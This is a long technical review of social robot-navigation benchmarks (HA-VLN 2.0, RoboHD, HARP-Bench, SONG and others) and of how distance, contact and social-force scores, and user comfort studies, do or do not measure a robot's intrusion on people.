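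0.4 × success + 0.2 × path efficiency + 0.2 × personal space compliance + 0.2 × share of runs without a collision

Personal space compliance (PSC) is the share of time steps in which the robot stays beyond a set distance from the nearest person. Raising PSC by ten percentage points adds two points to the total score, as much as raising the success rate by five. But a failed run usually scores zero for path efficiency as well, so if successful runs take nearly the shortest path, ten points of PSC make up for only about three points of success.

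A collision that also makes the run a failure can lower this total by up to 0.8, even though the coefficient for avoiding collisions is only 0.2, because the run also loses its credit for success and efficiency. A robot that crowds someone for the entire run without touching them, then arrives by the shortest path, loses only 0.2. A developer who wants a higher total will therefore work on preventing collisions first, and will give people more room only when doing so barely lowers the success rate.

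### Instructions not to disturb people

*HA-VLN 2.0* appears to represent people's activities in much more detail. In this benchmark by Dong, Wu and colleagues (2026), the robot has to follow written directions through a building, a task known as vision-and-language navigation. The simulator contains 910 human figures in 90 buildings. They perform 172 kinds of activity, such as running on a treadmill or pacing while talking on the phone, and some form groups of up to four. Most stay roughly where they are. Even among those that move about, some 60 per cent cover no more than a metre.

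Dong and colleagues used two language models to add the simulated people's activities to an existing collection of instructions, refining the prompts over several rounds. The average instruction grew from 27 words to 112. In one, the robot is supposed to go through a bedroom without disturbing a man who is looking for something he has lost. In another, it is supposed to stop at the entrance to an office without getting in a photographer's way.

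Dong and colleagues score the robot on four measures: total collision rate, collision rate, final distance from the goal, and success rate, which requires stopping close to the goal without a collision. They say the collision rate reflects "the proportion of socially inappropriate interactions". None of the four measures depends on whether the man kept searching. If the robot stops between him and the drawer he is about to open, then continues to its goal, it has broken the instruction but can still get full marks.

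The benchmark has a personal-space rule that varies with how the robot moves. In the discrete mode, where the robot jumps between fixed viewpoints, the threshold is three metres. In the continuous mode, where it normally moves forward a quarter of a metre at a time, the rule applies only when the robot's and the person's collision volumes overlap, so personal space extends no further than the person's body.

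The formula for the total collision rate also contains an allowance:

total collision rate = Σ (cᵢ − aᵢ) / L

Here L is the number of episodes, cᵢ is the number of time steps with a collision in episode i, and aᵢ is the number of critical human activities on the reference route, such as a close pass or a crowded room. An episode with six collision steps and two such activities on its route contributes four.

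The success rate uses the same subtraction and requires the result to be zero. A robot that collides twice on that route can therefore count as collision-free. Taken literally, the formula would fail a robot that touched nobody, because zero minus two is not zero. The software presumably treats negative results as zero, in which case both robots get the same score.

How often the simulator checks for contact makes an even larger difference. Dong and colleagues varied the length of the robot's step while checking only at the end of each one. When the step increased from the usual 0.25 metres to one metre, the total collision rate in unfamiliar buildings for BEVBert, one of the navigation policies they tested, fell from 4.71 to 0.63. Success rose from 21 to 26 per cent. The longer steps let the robot jump past people without the simulator registering a collision. When they kept the one-metre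 steps but checked every quarter of a metre, the collision rate rose to 26.97 and success fell to 0.4 per cent.

### People and cylinders

Dong and colleagues ran a further experiment to find out whether it matters that the obstacles are people. They replaced the human figures with cylinders and tested three policies again:

| | Total collision rate: people | Cylinders | Success: people | Cylinders |
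|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVBert (continuous) | 5.11 | 3.25 | 17% | 19% |
| ETPNav (continuous) | 6.12 | 4.47 | 10% | 14% |
| Rec (PREVALENT) (discrete) | 0.27 | 0.19 | 27% | 26% |

Collisions fell by a quarter to just over a third. Dong and colleagues conclude that robots treat people as more than generic moving obstacles.

The experiment does not support this conclusion. A cylinder differs from a person in shape, appearance and movement, if it moves at all. A person's arms stick out and their body bends and steps sideways, so a robot is more likely to touch a person than a cylinder even if it treats both as obstacles. The robots also navigate by camera, and a plain cylinder may be easier to recognise as an obstacle. Either difference could reduce collisions with the cylinder even if the robot does not respond to anything human.

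These robots touched people more often than they touched cylinders, which suggests that people are harder obstacles to avoid. A robot that recognised people and took special care around them should touch them less often than cylinders.

The robots also probably could not have learned to treat people differently from other obstacles. Dong and colleagues report results for the two continuous policies with the complete set of people, including the groups and longer movements they left out of the comparison above. These results are identical to those they report elsewhere for versions of the same policies trained only in a simulator without people. The cylinder experiment therefore seems to have tested robots that had never encountered a person in training.

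A better test would keep the bodies and their movements the same and change only the activity. For example, two people could stand facing each other, talking in one version and waiting silently in the other, and the experimenters would tell the robot in its instructions which they were doing. If the robot went around the pair when they were talking but between them when they were silent, it would be responding to more than the shape of the obstacle. The four scores would not measure this difference, so the experimenters would have to measure the route separately.

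Training with simulated people seems to help robots avoid real ones. Dong and colleagues tested their policies on a four-legged robot in offices, living rooms, hallways and lobbies. With two to four volunteers moving about, their better policy succeeded in 12 per cent of runs after ordinary training and 18 per cent after training with simulated people. The version trained with simulated people succeeded in 44 per cent of runs without volunteers. Detailed human figures can therefore be useful for training even if the scores ignore what the figures are doing. The results do not show whether the volunteers found the robot less annoying.

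### Kitchens where any touch is a failure

The robots so far only have to travel. RoboHD, a benchmark that Chen, Zong and colleagues (2026) introduce in *Tripwire*, places a robot with an arm in a simulated kitchen and has it do chores while a person is around. It takes 42 tasks from an existing collection, RoboCasa365, and adds a person to each in four ways, which makes 168 scenes:

- The person mops or sweeps on the robot's route.
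- The person moves something the robot needs, such as a plate.
- The person changes the state of the kitchen, for instance by closing the fridge.
- The person does work of their own, such as chopping or grating, within a metre of the robot.

An episode succeeds only if the robot completes the task and never touches the person. The person has no physical body in the simulator, so the robot's arm could pass through them. To detect contact, the simulator fits capsules to the person's skeleton and boxes to the robot, and tests whether any capsule touches a box.

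The strongest policy that Chen, Zong and colleagues tested, Xiaomi-Robotics-1, completed 61.9 per cent of the scenes without a person and 20.8 per cent with one. It touched the person in 86 of the 168 scenes. Some of the drop comes from extra work the person creates, such as reopening a fridge the person has closed. But the policy succeeded in only 23.8 per cent of the scenes where the person works nearby without changing anything the robot needs. Current robots are evidently bad at avoiding contact with people, so a strict contact rule is worth having.

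The rule covers only physical contact. If the robot's gripper swings two centimetres past the knife hand of a woman chopping onions, the episode can still count as a success. If she leaned back to let the arm through, the robot would benefit from the extra distance, but the simulated person does not react this way. Her stages of activity depend on the robot's progress with its task, and she is scripted to retreat only in scenes where she blocks the route.

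Chen, Zong and colleagues' main proposal is a system in which a language model supervises the robot's policy and writes small monitoring programs, called tripwires, that halt the robot when something needs attention. The model can rewrite its tripwire as the situation changes. For comparison, they tried a fixed tripwire that gave people more room by holding the robot still whenever the person was within 0.6 metres.

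In tests by Chen, Zong and colleagues, the fixed rule avoided contact in 86.0 per cent of the scenes used to measure safety, the best result of any version. It succeeded in 16.1 per cent of all scenes, compared with 20.8 per cent for the unsupervised policy, which touched the person in about half of them. On success alone, a robot that waits for people therefore ranks below one that often hits them. Chen, Zong and colleagues make this problem visible by reporting safety next to success, but their safety figure is also a count of contacts. The robot gets no credit in either figure for waiting at a distance.

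The system with the highest success rate, 38.7 per cent, works much closer to people. Its language model writes tripwires from a template that halts the robot 0.6 metres from a moving person but 0.3 metres from one who has stood still for five seconds. This rule lets the robot keep working beside someone who is busy, which is a sensible way to finish chores in a narrow kitchen, and it cut contacts from 86 to 32. But the robot also comes closest to people who are standing at their own work, who may be the ones concentrating hardest.

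### Counting time at close range

*HARP-Bench* (2026), by Zhou, Zong and colleagues, has 37 tabletop tasks in which a robot arm works near an animated person. As in RoboHD, a collision fails the episode. Zhou and colleagues also report the share of time the robot spends less than ten centimetres from the person and the average closest approach.

The tests included learned policies and two expert programs that share grasping and planning skills. One program receives the person's pose and the timing of their actions, and the other receives neither.

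| | Success | Episodes with a collision | Time closer than 10 cm | Average closest approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert with information about the person | 99% | 0% | 5.7% | 15.8 cm |
| Expert without it | 48% | 29.9% | 9.4% | 12.6 cm |
| π₀, a large pretrained policy | 19% | 20.7% | 8.8% | 9.5 cm |
| ACT, a smaller imitation-learning policy | 10% | 10.2% | 8.0% | 13.3 cm |

π₀ succeeded more often than any other learned policy but collided twice as often as ACT. A developer who looked only at success would choose the robot that hits people more, even though every collision already counts as a failure. Part of ACT's advantage may come from doing less, since an arm that gets stuck early has fewer chances to hit anyone. Chen, Zong and colleagues guard against this in RoboHD by measuring safety only in scenes that at least one version of the system can solve without the person.

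The expert with full information never touched anyone, but it spent more than a twentieth of its time within ten centimetres of the person. Its closest approach averaged about sixteen centimetres. The benchmark treats this expert as an example of nearly perfect performance, yet people might well find it unpleasant to work next to. Zhou and colleagues call the ten-centimetre threshold their own convention. They took the idea from a technical standard for robots that share a workspace with people. The separation required by that standard depends on speed, but their threshold is the same for slow and fast arms. They also state that their measures do not directly capture social comfort or whether the robot waits when it should.

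### Who interrupts whom

In HARP-Bench's "interruption" condition, one of four, the person interrupts the robot, for example by picking up and inspecting an object that the robot was about to use. In RoboHD's "human disturbance", the person also disturbs the robot, by mopping the floor or closing the fridge. These are the right tests of whether a robot can keep working in a busy kitchen, but they leave out cases where the robot interrupts the person, for example by taking a bowl the person needs to finish a job.

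In two of the other conditions, the person's behaviour shows the robot what to do or completes part of its task. In the remaining condition, "co-presence", the person is closest to a bystander, doing unrelated work while the robot does its own. The expert with information about the person succeeded in 98 per cent of these episodes, and the expert without it in 97 per cent. A robot that handles objects well can therefore do almost perfectly in this condition without taking any account of the person beside it.

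Zhou and colleagues left co-presence, where the person is busy with something else, out of their tests on a real robot arm. That condition depends more directly on the distance between person and robot, which their equipment could not measure precisely. They tested only the two conditions where task success was informative enough, in which the person helps with the task or gets in its way.

Zhou and colleagues compare their benchmark with seven others that test robots on handling objects or working with people. Four, RoboTwin 2.0, VLABench, RoboCasa and RoboWits, have no active person in the workspace. In PARTNR and HumanTHOR, people act while the robot works, but neither benchmark tests detailed control of the arm. Human-Robot Gym includes people and arm control, but Zhou and colleagues classify its people as inactive during the test. They chose the comparison to show what their own benchmark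 adds, so it is not a survey of the field, and it does not cover benchmarks designed specifically for household safety.

One reason to leave people out is that they slow the simulation. In HARP-Bench, adding a motionless figure cut the rendering speed from 203 frames a second to 99, and animating the figure reduced it to 90, which is still about four and a half times as fast as real time. A developer who leaves the person out saves computing time but can't find out whether the robot would have hit them.

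## Measuring comfort by distance: personal space scores

Distance is the easiest measure of intrusion to compute, because a simulator that tests for contact already has the necessary positions. Most distance scores derive from the work of the anthropologist Edward Hall, who coined "proxemics" for the study of the distances people keep from one another.

### Hall's four zones

Hall started with voices. He and the linguist George Trager wanted to know how many steps lie between a whisper and a shout, so Trager stood still while Hall talked to him from different distances. When both agreed that Hall's voice had shifted, they measured the distance. They found eight steps. After watching people in social situations, Hall decided that eight were too many, and in *The Hidden Dimension* (1966) he described four zones:

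- Intimate: from touching to 0.45 metres (18 inches), for comforting, embracing or whispering.
- Personal: from 0.45 to 1.2 metres (4 feet), for talk between friends. At the outer edge, two people can just touch fingers if both stretch out an arm.
- Social: from 1.2 to 3.6 metres (12 feet), for business between people who don't know each other well.
- Public: beyond 3.6 metres, for lectures and speeches.

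Hall based his descriptions of the zones on observations of and interviews with healthy, middle-class adults, mostly from the north-eastern seaboard of the United States, many of them in business or the professions. He warned that the zones did not represent people in general, or even Americans in general.

Hall also explained the zones partly by what the senses pick up. At intimate distance a person can feel another's warmth and smell their breath, and at social distance they can't. A robot gives off different cues, such as motor noise that may be audible from the next room, so there is no particular reason to expect its zones to end where a human stranger's do. Hall was also describing how people position themselves when they interact, whereas roboticists use his zones as limits for robots that are only passing through.

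### Turning zones into scores

Suppose a robot drives six metres in a straight line and passes a standing person halfway. At their closest, their centres are 0.8 metres apart. If the robot's radius is 0.25 metres and the person's is 0.3, the gap between their surfaces is 0.25 metres.

The most common distance score is personal space compliance:

PSC = time steps in which the nearest person is at least D away / all time steps

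With a threshold D of 1.0 metre between midpoints, the robot is too close for 2 × √(1.0² − 0.8²) = 1.2 metres, or a fifth, of its path, so at a steady speed PSC is 80 per cent. With a threshold of 0.5 metres, PSC is 100 per cent.

The robot's speed affects PSC because PSC counts time. If the robot normally travels at one metre per second but halves its speed near the person, PSC drops to 67 per cent. If it doubles its speed there, PSC rises to 89 per cent. Francis and colleagues list speed as one of the causes of discomfort, so the faster pass scores higher here even though people would probably like it less.

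The name "space compliance" can also mislead. In their table of recommended measures, Francis and colleagues describe it as the share of a run in which the nearest person is *closer* than the threshold distance, so a high figure would be bad. *Finding the Easy Way Through* (Probst, Wenzel and colleagues, 2025) more clearly calls that quantity the space violation rate. Readers comparing two papers need to check whether a high figure is good or bad in each.

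Minimum distance is the smallest distance between the robot and any person during the run, here 0.8 metres. One close approach is enough to lower it, however long the run, but it doesn't measure how long the robot stayed that close. A robot that briefly passes someone at 0.8 metres gets the same result as one that follows them at that distance for ten minutes.

Time spent in each zone keeps more of the detail:

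share of time in a zone = time steps with a ≤ distance < b / all time steps

Here a and b are the zone's inner and outer limits. If the simulator measures between midpoints, the robot in the example spends 30 per cent of its run in the person's personal zone and 70 per cent in the social zone. If it measures between surfaces, the robot spends 20 per cent of the same run in the intimate zone, 32 per cent in the personal zone and 48 per cent in the social zone.

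Time to collision is how long it would take the robot and the person to touch if both kept their present speed and direction:

t = (−p·v − √((p·v)² − |v|²(|p|² − R²))) / |v|²

In this formula, p is the person's position relative to the robot, v is their velocity relative to the robot, and R is the sum of the two radii. If t or the number under the root is negative, they will not collide. With the radii above, a robot and a person four metres apart and closing at two metres per second will collide in 1.7 seconds. Francis and colleagues recommend reporting the lowest value of t in the run.

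This is the only one of the four scores that can indicate danger while the robot and the person are still far apart, so it can distinguish a robot that swerves early from one that swerves at the last moment. But it has no finite value when a robot passes a centimetre from a person's elbow, or when a cart follows a patient down a corridor at the patient's pace.

### Half a metre, one metre or three

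Thresholds vary by a factor of six between benchmarks, and their designers often leave out whether they measure between midpoints or surfaces. The table shows what PSC would be for the six-metre drive under each combination:

| Threshold | Measured between midpoints | Measured between surfaces |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 100% | 77% |
| 1.0 m | 80% | 56% |
| 3.0 m | 4% | 0% |

*SONG*, a benchmark by Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), uses the half-metre threshold. It renders rooms and people with Gaussian splatting, which builds a picture from clouds of tiny coloured blobs and looks much more like a camera image than ordinary computer graphics do. A language model chooses sensible trips for the simulated people, such as from reception to a desk. They then follow fixed paths and do not react to the robot.

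Huang and colleagues define PSC as the share of steps in which the nearest person is at least 0.5 metres away, but they do not state whether this distance is measured between midpoints or surfaces. For contact, they treat the robot as a volume with a radius of 0.2 metres and count how many of a person's blobs have their centres inside it, so the person has no fixed radius. If a person's radius were 0.3 metres, as in some other benchmarks, the two would touch when their midpoints were 0.5 metres apart, and PSC would be little more than a second contact test if it were measured between midpoints. The threshold would cover slightly more than Hall's intimate zone if it were measured between surfaces.

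Zhang and colleagues use a threshold of 1.0 metre in SocialNav-Map, as does the earlier *From Cognition to Precognition* (2024), which introduced a learned policy called Falcon and the two collections of simulated buildings that Zhang and colleagues test on. Both papers justify the threshold by citing the collision radii, 0.3 metres for the person and 0.25 for the robot. The radii are relevant only if the distance is measured between the centres of the person and the robot, so it probably is. In that case, one metre leaves a gap of 0.45 metres between them, which is the outer limit of Hall's intimate zone. Neither paper mentions this match, and it may be a coincidence.

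HA-VLN 2.0 (Dong et al.) applies the three-metre threshold in its discrete mode. In that mode, the simulator stores each person as a point on a flat map with a distance to the robot, which suggests that the distance is measured between the midpoints of the person and the robot. Three metres is well into Hall's social zone. Few living rooms are big enough for a robot to cross while staying that far from someone on the sofa, so in most homes a robot would break this rule just by being in the room.

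A designer can defend any of these numbers for some purpose, but readers can't safely compare a PSC of 90 per cent from one paper with 90 per cent from another. Francis and colleagues ask researchers to choose thresholds that suit the setting and to report them. Researchers would also need to report the endpoints of the measurement, because changing the endpoints in the example changes the score by more than 20 points.

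### High compliance, many collisions

Huang and colleagues tested four existing navigation policies on 500 episodes. For comparison, five people steered the simulated robot with a keyboard, using only its camera view and the direction of the goal. These are the results for the easiest 200 episodes:

| | Success | Runs that ended by hitting a person | PSC | Average closest approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
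| Human operators | 95.5% | 2.5% | 90.8% | 0.80 m |
| NavDP | 12.5% | 47.5% | 96.9% | 0.71 m |
| NoMaD | 21.5% | 3.0% | 92.9% | 1.05 m |
| iPlanner | 15.0% | 45.0% | 87.6% | 0.76 m |
| SocialNav | 19.0% | 53.5% | 87.5% | 0.71 m |

NavDP hit someone in almost half of its runs and had the highest PSC. The human operators hit someone in one run in forty, but their PSC was six points lower. In the hardest episodes, the operators had the lowest PSC of the five, at 85.2 per cent, though they succeeded in 80 per cent of runs and no policy succeeded in more than 3 per cent.

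A collision takes very little time. The robot moves at up to half a metre per second and the people at up to one, so in a head-on encounter they cover the last half-metre in a third to half of a second. The simulator records ten steps per second, so this takes three to five steps, which lowers PSC by at most 2.5 points in a 200-step run. The collision then ends the run, so the robot never has to get past the next person. Similarly, NoMaD kept its distance from people partly because 73.5 per cent of its runs ended against walls or furniture. When an operator steers the robot through the whole room, it spends more time near people because it reaches them.

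The operators are an imperfect model of courtesy because they could not see to the sides and the simulated people could not report how comfortable they were. Even so, a score that ranks NavDP above the operators is hard to accept as a measure of comfort. Closest approach ranks the operators above NavDP, at 0.80 metres to 0.71, but it ranks NoMaD first, which mostly drove into obstacles.

PSC also varies little in *From Cognition to Precognition*. Across four navigation methods and two sets of buildings, it stayed between 87 and 93 per cent, while the rate of collisions with people ranged from 32 to 58 per cent. Adding Falcon's prediction of where people will walk and a penalty for getting in their way to a basic policy cut the collision rate from 53.5 to 43.0 per cent, but PSC fell slightly, from 90.8 to 89.6 per cent.

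PSC varies little between methods, which weakens it further when a benchmark adds it to other scores. Zhang and colleagues give PSC and collision avoidance the same coefficient, 0.2, in their total score. Across the five methods they compare in the larger set of buildings, differences in PSC can change the total by at most 0.8 points, while differences in collisions can change it by up to 4.6. Personal space therefore has about a sixth as much influence on the total as collisions, despite the equal coefficients.

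Much of the problem comes from counting steps the robot takes with nobody nearby. If the robot in the six-metre example drives another six metres along an empty corridor, its PSC rises from 80 to 90 per cent, though nothing has changed for the person it passed. Francis and colleagues acknowledge that some moments in a run matter more socially than others, and suggest giving those more weight. One simple way is to count only the steps in which someone is within two metres. The example then scores 67 per cent with or without the extra corridor. This stops empty stretches from raising the score but still leaves out whatever would have happened after a collision, so PSC only makes sense alongside the collision and success rates.

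### Spaces with a front and a back

The scores so far draw a circle around the person. Many roboticists have argued that personal space reaches further ahead, where people look and walk, and that it grows when they move. In her doctoral thesis *Social Robot Navigation* (2010), Rachel Kirby represents this as a smooth hill of cost that is highest at the person and falls off at different rates in each direction:

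cost = e^(−d² / 2σ²), with σ = max(2v, 0.5) in front, two thirds of that to the sides and half of it behind

Here d is the distance in metres straight ahead, to the side or behind, and v is the speed in metres per second. When the person is standing still, a robot half a metre away has a cost of 0.61 in front, 0.32 to the side and 0.14 behind. In front, the cost drops to 0.14 at one metre. If the person walks towards a parked robot at one metre per second, the cost one metre in front of them is 0.88.

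This shape encourages a robot to pass behind people rather than cut across their path. It suits the discomfort of being blocked or crowded by something in view, but it handles startle badly because the penalty is lowest where a person can't see the robot coming. A robot that learned from it would prefer to pass close behind the woman with the letter. Francis and colleagues mention another measure that could fill this gap, a "visibility index" based on the distance and angle at which the robot first enters someone's field of view.

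The social individual index (SII) uses the same kind of hill as a score. In its simplest form, with a round hill, it is:

SII = the largest value of e^(−d² / 2σ²) over all the people present

The index runs from almost 0 when everyone is far away to 1 when the robot's midpoint coincides with someone's. With σ set at 0.45 metres, the robot that passes at 0.8 metres reaches 0.21. Unlike PSC, the index has no sharp cutoff, so a pass at 0.99 metres counts almost the same as one at 1.01. But the designer still has to choose σ, which determines how much a given distance counts, as the threshold does in PSC.

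The social group index (SGI) places another hill at the centre of a group. Suppose two people stand talking 1.6 metres apart. One robot drives midway between them, 0.8 metres from each, and another passes behind one of them at the same distance from that person. PSC, minimum distance and a round SII cannot distinguish the two routes at their closest point. With a group hill whose σ is 0.8 metres, SGI peaks at 1 for the route between them and 0.14 for the route behind.

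That is a real improvement over measuring each person separately, but the simulator has to record which people form a group. If it stores only positions, it can't distinguish two friends talking from two strangers waiting for a lift. Dong and colleagues have this information, because their simulated buildings contain 72 interacting pairs, 59 groups of three and 15 groups of four, all placed deliberately and checked by hand. These data are enough to calculate a group index for every run, but none of the benchmark's four measures is a group index.

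### Adding up social forces

Some benchmarks use the social force model to score a robot as well as to move the crowd. One version, social work, adds up the sizes of the forces:

social work = sum over all time steps of (force of the people on the robot + forces of the robot on each person)

This metric measures how much pushing occurred, according to the model. Despite its name, it is not work in the physics sense of force multiplied by distance.

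One advantage of Helbing and Molnár's published force formula over PSC is that it distinguishes degrees of closeness. Under the formula, a standing person repels a robot with a force of 0.95 at 0.6 metres and 0.26 at 0.99 metres, whereas PSC with a one-metre threshold counts both distances as equal violations.

The forces also depend on the direction in which everyone is moving. Suppose a robot is moving along a corridor at one metre per second and a person is 2.5 metres further along. In Helbing and Molnár's model, the robot's repulsive potential at the person's position is about five times as high if the robot is heading straight for them as it is if the robot will pass a metre to one side. PSC is still perfect in both cases because the robot has not yet come within a metre of anyone.

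Probst and colleagues at Honda use this property to judge how a conflict develops. They observe that the force between two walkers usually falls faster when both give way than when only one does. A high average could therefore indicate that a robot leaves others to avoid it, even if each person jumps aside in time and nobody's personal space is breached.

Probst and colleagues' Probabilistic Gap Planner searches for gaps in a crowd up to eight seconds ahead and steers a robot towards them, while a second program avoids immediate collisions. They tested the planner with three such programs: ORCA, a social force model, and the dynamic window approach, which chooses from the speeds and turns the robot can manage in the next moment. The robot had to cross a ten-by-ten-metre square containing between one and 100 simulated pedestrians, with 100 runs at each density.

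Without the new gap planner, a different program did worst on each score. The social-force robot was within a metre of someone most often, and ORCA least often, partly because it took long detours. The dynamic window robot had the worst average force score, and the other two did much better. Adding the gap planner improved both scores for all three programs, but usually made the path slightly longer.

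The disagreement supports the idea that force contains information that distance lacks, but it may also come from how the two scores are calculated. Probst and colleagues count closeness only while the robot is moving, because they assume a stationary robot is not responsible for avoiding anyone. They average force over all time steps, and include only the force on the robot, not on the people. A robot that often stops in the middle of a crowd could therefore look good on one score and bad on the other.

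The social-force robot also has a built-in advantage, since it steers by the same kind of force that the score adds up. Its average force was lower than the dynamic window robot's, yet it was touching someone in 1.34 per cent of time steps, compared with 0.25 per cent for the dynamic window robot. Because this measure of tension can improve while contact becomes more common, it needs checking against real people before anyone treats it as a measure of comfort.

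### Crowds, cultures and activities

In a crowd, everyone is close to someone. If people stood scattered at random over a floor, a robot that took no notice of them would have nobody within a distance D for this share of the time:

e^(−π × D² × people per square metre)

With a one-metre threshold, that is 73 per cent at one person per ten square metres, 21 per cent at one per two square metres, and 4 per cent at one per square metre. Probst and colleagues' simulations cover this whole range. The score depends as much on the crowd as on the robot, so a PSC of 60 per cent could be poor in a quiet hall and excellent in a packed one.

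The usual reply is to compare robots only in the same crowd, as Probst and colleagues do by starting every program from identical random positions. Another is to lower the threshold where space is short, since a robot may have to come closer in a narrow corridor, as Francis and colleagues accept. Both are sensible, but a lower threshold only reflects what people put up with. Hall noticed that passengers in packed trains stay as still as they can and stare past one another, so they seem to be coping with the closeness rather than comfortable with it. If a robot could wait for the next lift, it is not excused for getting into a full one just because the people inside are already standing close together.

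Hall's numbers also come from one group of Americans, and the right threshold may differ between Boston and Cairo. Francis and colleagues cite studies of cultural norms around robots which concluded that the question needs more work. Using the wrong threshold can change how robots rank against each other. Suppose one robot follows a walking person for six metres at a distance of 0.8 metres, and another drives six metres past a standing person, coming within 0.6 metres. With a one-metre threshold, the follower scores 0 per cent and the passer 73, but with a threshold of 0.7 metres, the follower scores 100 per cent and the passer 88.

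Reporting the whole distribution of distances would avoid this problem, because readers could apply their own threshold. Francis and colleagues recommend histograms alongside averages because averages hide outliers. In a simulator, this requires no extra measurement, since all the distances are already recorded.

Activities are harder to account for because they change the shape of the space as well as its size. The instructions in Dong and colleagues' benchmark lead the robot past someone practising dance steps, a couple talking quietly so that nobody overhears, and a person checking their clothes in a mirror. The dancer may need two metres on every side. The couple might mind a robot lingering three metres away, particularly if it has a microphone. The person at the mirror needs the floor between themselves and the glass, and may not care what happens behind them. A single radius large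 enough for the dancer would keep robots out of much of the house. Any radius that kept the space in front of the mirror clear would also block floor that nobody is using.

The appropriate distance also depends on the robot's task. Francis and colleagues suggest that a delivery robot should arguably stay further from people than a robot guiding them. A benchmark could store a separate distance for each combination of human activity and robot task. Dong and colleagues already label what each of their simulated people is doing, but researchers would still have to determine the distances.

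Despite these problems, distance scores detect some intrusions that a contact test misses, such as a robot waiting just behind someone, trailing them down a hallway or squeezing past when there was room to go round. They are also easy to compute and repeatable, which is why Francis and colleagues recommend such measures for rejecting bad policies before anyone tests them on people. A robot that spends half its time within thirty centimetres of bystanders in an uncrowded building almost certainly needs more work, whichever threshold is right.

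## How people react when a real robot passes

Distance scores assume that people mind a robot more the closer it comes. Researchers cannot test this in simulation, so they have driven real robots past volunteers and asked how it felt.

### No collisions, but different comfort ratings

Jafari, Nguyen and Liu (2026), in *Stability and Comfort in Mobile Robot-Pedestrian Interactions*, had 32 volunteers walk down a hallway 3.2 metres wide towards a small wheeled robot. After each pass, the volunteers rated their comfort, the smoothness of the robot's movement, its distance and its speed on a scale from 1 to 5. The robot moved in one of four ways:

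- Social forces: it steered itself with a version of the social force model, so it reacted mainly to distance.
- Time-based forces: it used the same kind of model, but the push grew as the time left before a possible collision shrank.
- Slow remote control: an operator steered it at a fixed 1.4 metres per second, about walking pace.
- Fast remote control: an operator steered it at a fixed 2.8 metres per second, about the pace of a jog.

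Every volunteer met both autonomous versions and one of the remote-controlled ones, five times each. The researchers told them that the robot always drove itself.

| | Comfort (median) | Average closest approach | Path within 1.2 m of the person | Lowest projected time to collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social forces | 3 | 0.73 m | 14% | 0.58 s |
| Time-based forces | 4 | 0.99 m | 11% | 1.01 s |
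| Slow remote control | 4 | 0.95 m | 11% | 0.71 s |
| Fast remote control | 4 | 1.02 m | 10% | 0.53 s |

The robot never hit anyone, so all four versions would score the same on a contact test. The fast remote-controlled robot scored slightly better than the others on the two distance measures, although the volunteers found its speed uncomfortable.

Projected time to collision, in the last column, is the distance between the robot and the person divided by the speed at which that distance is shrinking. Unlike ordinary time to collision, it has a value even when the two are going to miss each other. If they pass in straight lines, its lowest value during the encounter is:

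2 × sideways distance / relative speed

If the volunteers walked at 1.2 metres per second, this gives 0.73 seconds for the slow remote-controlled robot and 0.51 for the fast one, close to the measured values. The measure combines distance and speed, so when the relative speed doubles, the robot has to pass twice as far away to get the same value.

The volunteers were more comfortable when the robot used time-based forces than when it used social forces, which Jafari and colleagues attribute to the longer time to collision. But the time-based robot also drove more slowly and stayed 26 centimetres further away, so the ratings cannot show which of these differences people liked.

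The volunteers preferred the slow remote-controlled robot to the time-based one, and time and distance do not explain this either. The remote-controlled robot passed at nearly the same distance and left them less time, yet the middle half of its comfort ratings ran from 4 to 5, compared with 3 to 4 for the time-based robot. Jafari and colleagues suspect the reason was smoothness, which had a median rating of 5 for both remote-controlled versions and 4 for the autonomous ones. They do not know what made the movement feel smooth. The remote-controlled robots moved at a constant speed because the operators could only steer, and this may be one reason. In pilot tests, operators who could also change speed often slowed down, so the remote-controlled robots do not show how a considerate person would drive.

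The volunteers were 26 years old on average, and 20 of the 32 already knew mobile robots. Before the trials, they rated their trust in robots to operate safely around people at an average of 3.84 out of 5. A warier group might have given lower ratings throughout.

### How much room is enough

Neggers, Cuijpers and colleagues tested distance more systematically in *The effect of robot speed on comfortable passing distances* (2022). In their first experiment, 32 people walked along a corridor past Pepper, a humanoid robot 1.2 metres tall. Pepper drove in a straight line at 0.35 metres per second, much slower than a normal walk, and passed at nine distances between 0.5 and 1.3 metres, measured from the person's midpoint to the robot's.

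On a scale from 1 to 7, average comfort rose from 4.12 at half a metre to 6.65 at 1.1 metres. Beyond 0.9 metres, another ten centimetres made no significant difference. These results give some support to the one-metre threshold for personal space compliance in SocialNav-Map, and less to the half-metre threshold in SONG, if that is also a distance between midpoints. The three-metre threshold in HA-VLN 2.0 is far beyond the distance at which comfort levelled off, at least for a slow robot in a corridor.

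These distances do not match Hall's zones. Neggers and colleagues calculate that a comfort rating of 6 corresponds to 0.8 metres between the midpoints of the robot and the person, or a gap of about 36 centimetres. That is inside Hall's intimate zone, yet people were comfortable. However, Hall was describing people who interact, and Pepper only drove past. Neggers and colleagues also say they chose the rating of 6 arbitrarily, since comfort rises gradually with distance and has no natural cutoff.

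Encounters in which a robot approaches someone to interact are closer to Hall's situations, but his limits are too wide for some of them and too narrow for others. *Determining Shape and Size of Personal Space of a Human* (Neggers, Cuijpers and colleagues, 2021) reviews two examples. In experiments by Walters and colleagues, about 40 per cent of participants accepted a robot closer than 0.45 metres, perhaps because they did not see it as a social being. When Torta and colleagues asked older people to stop a small humanoid robot at a comfortable distance for interaction, the participants stopped it 1.6 to 1.8 metres away, further than people usually stand from one another.

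### Passing in front and behind

Neggers and colleagues studied the shape of personal space by having people stand still while a robot passed in front of them, behind them or to one side. Twenty people met Pepper, and another 21 met a wider, lower industrial robot on wheels. Both robots drove at 0.35 metres per second. The participants could turn their heads but had to keep their shoulders straight.

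| Average comfort (1 to 7) | In front | Left | Right | Behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pepper | 5.47 | 4.69 | 4.94 | 4.19 |
| Industrial robot | 5.36 | 4.97 | 5.05 | 4.87 |

People liked it least when the robot passed behind them. When Pepper passed to one side, they also preferred it to come from the front. Neggers and colleagues describe the relation between distance and comfort with a curve:

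comfort = 1 + a × (1 − e^(−d² / 2σ²))

Here d is the passing distance in centimetres, a determines how high comfort can rise, and σ determines how quickly it gets there. For Pepper, a is 6.15 and σ is 41.5 when it passes in front of someone, and 3.92 and 35.7 when it passes behind. On these curves, a pass 90 centimetres behind someone is about as comfortable as a pass 57 centimetres in front. The curve for passing behind levels off at 4.9, so extra room would never make a pass behind as comfortable as one in front can be. This is an extrapolation, because Pepper never passed more than 90 centimetres away.

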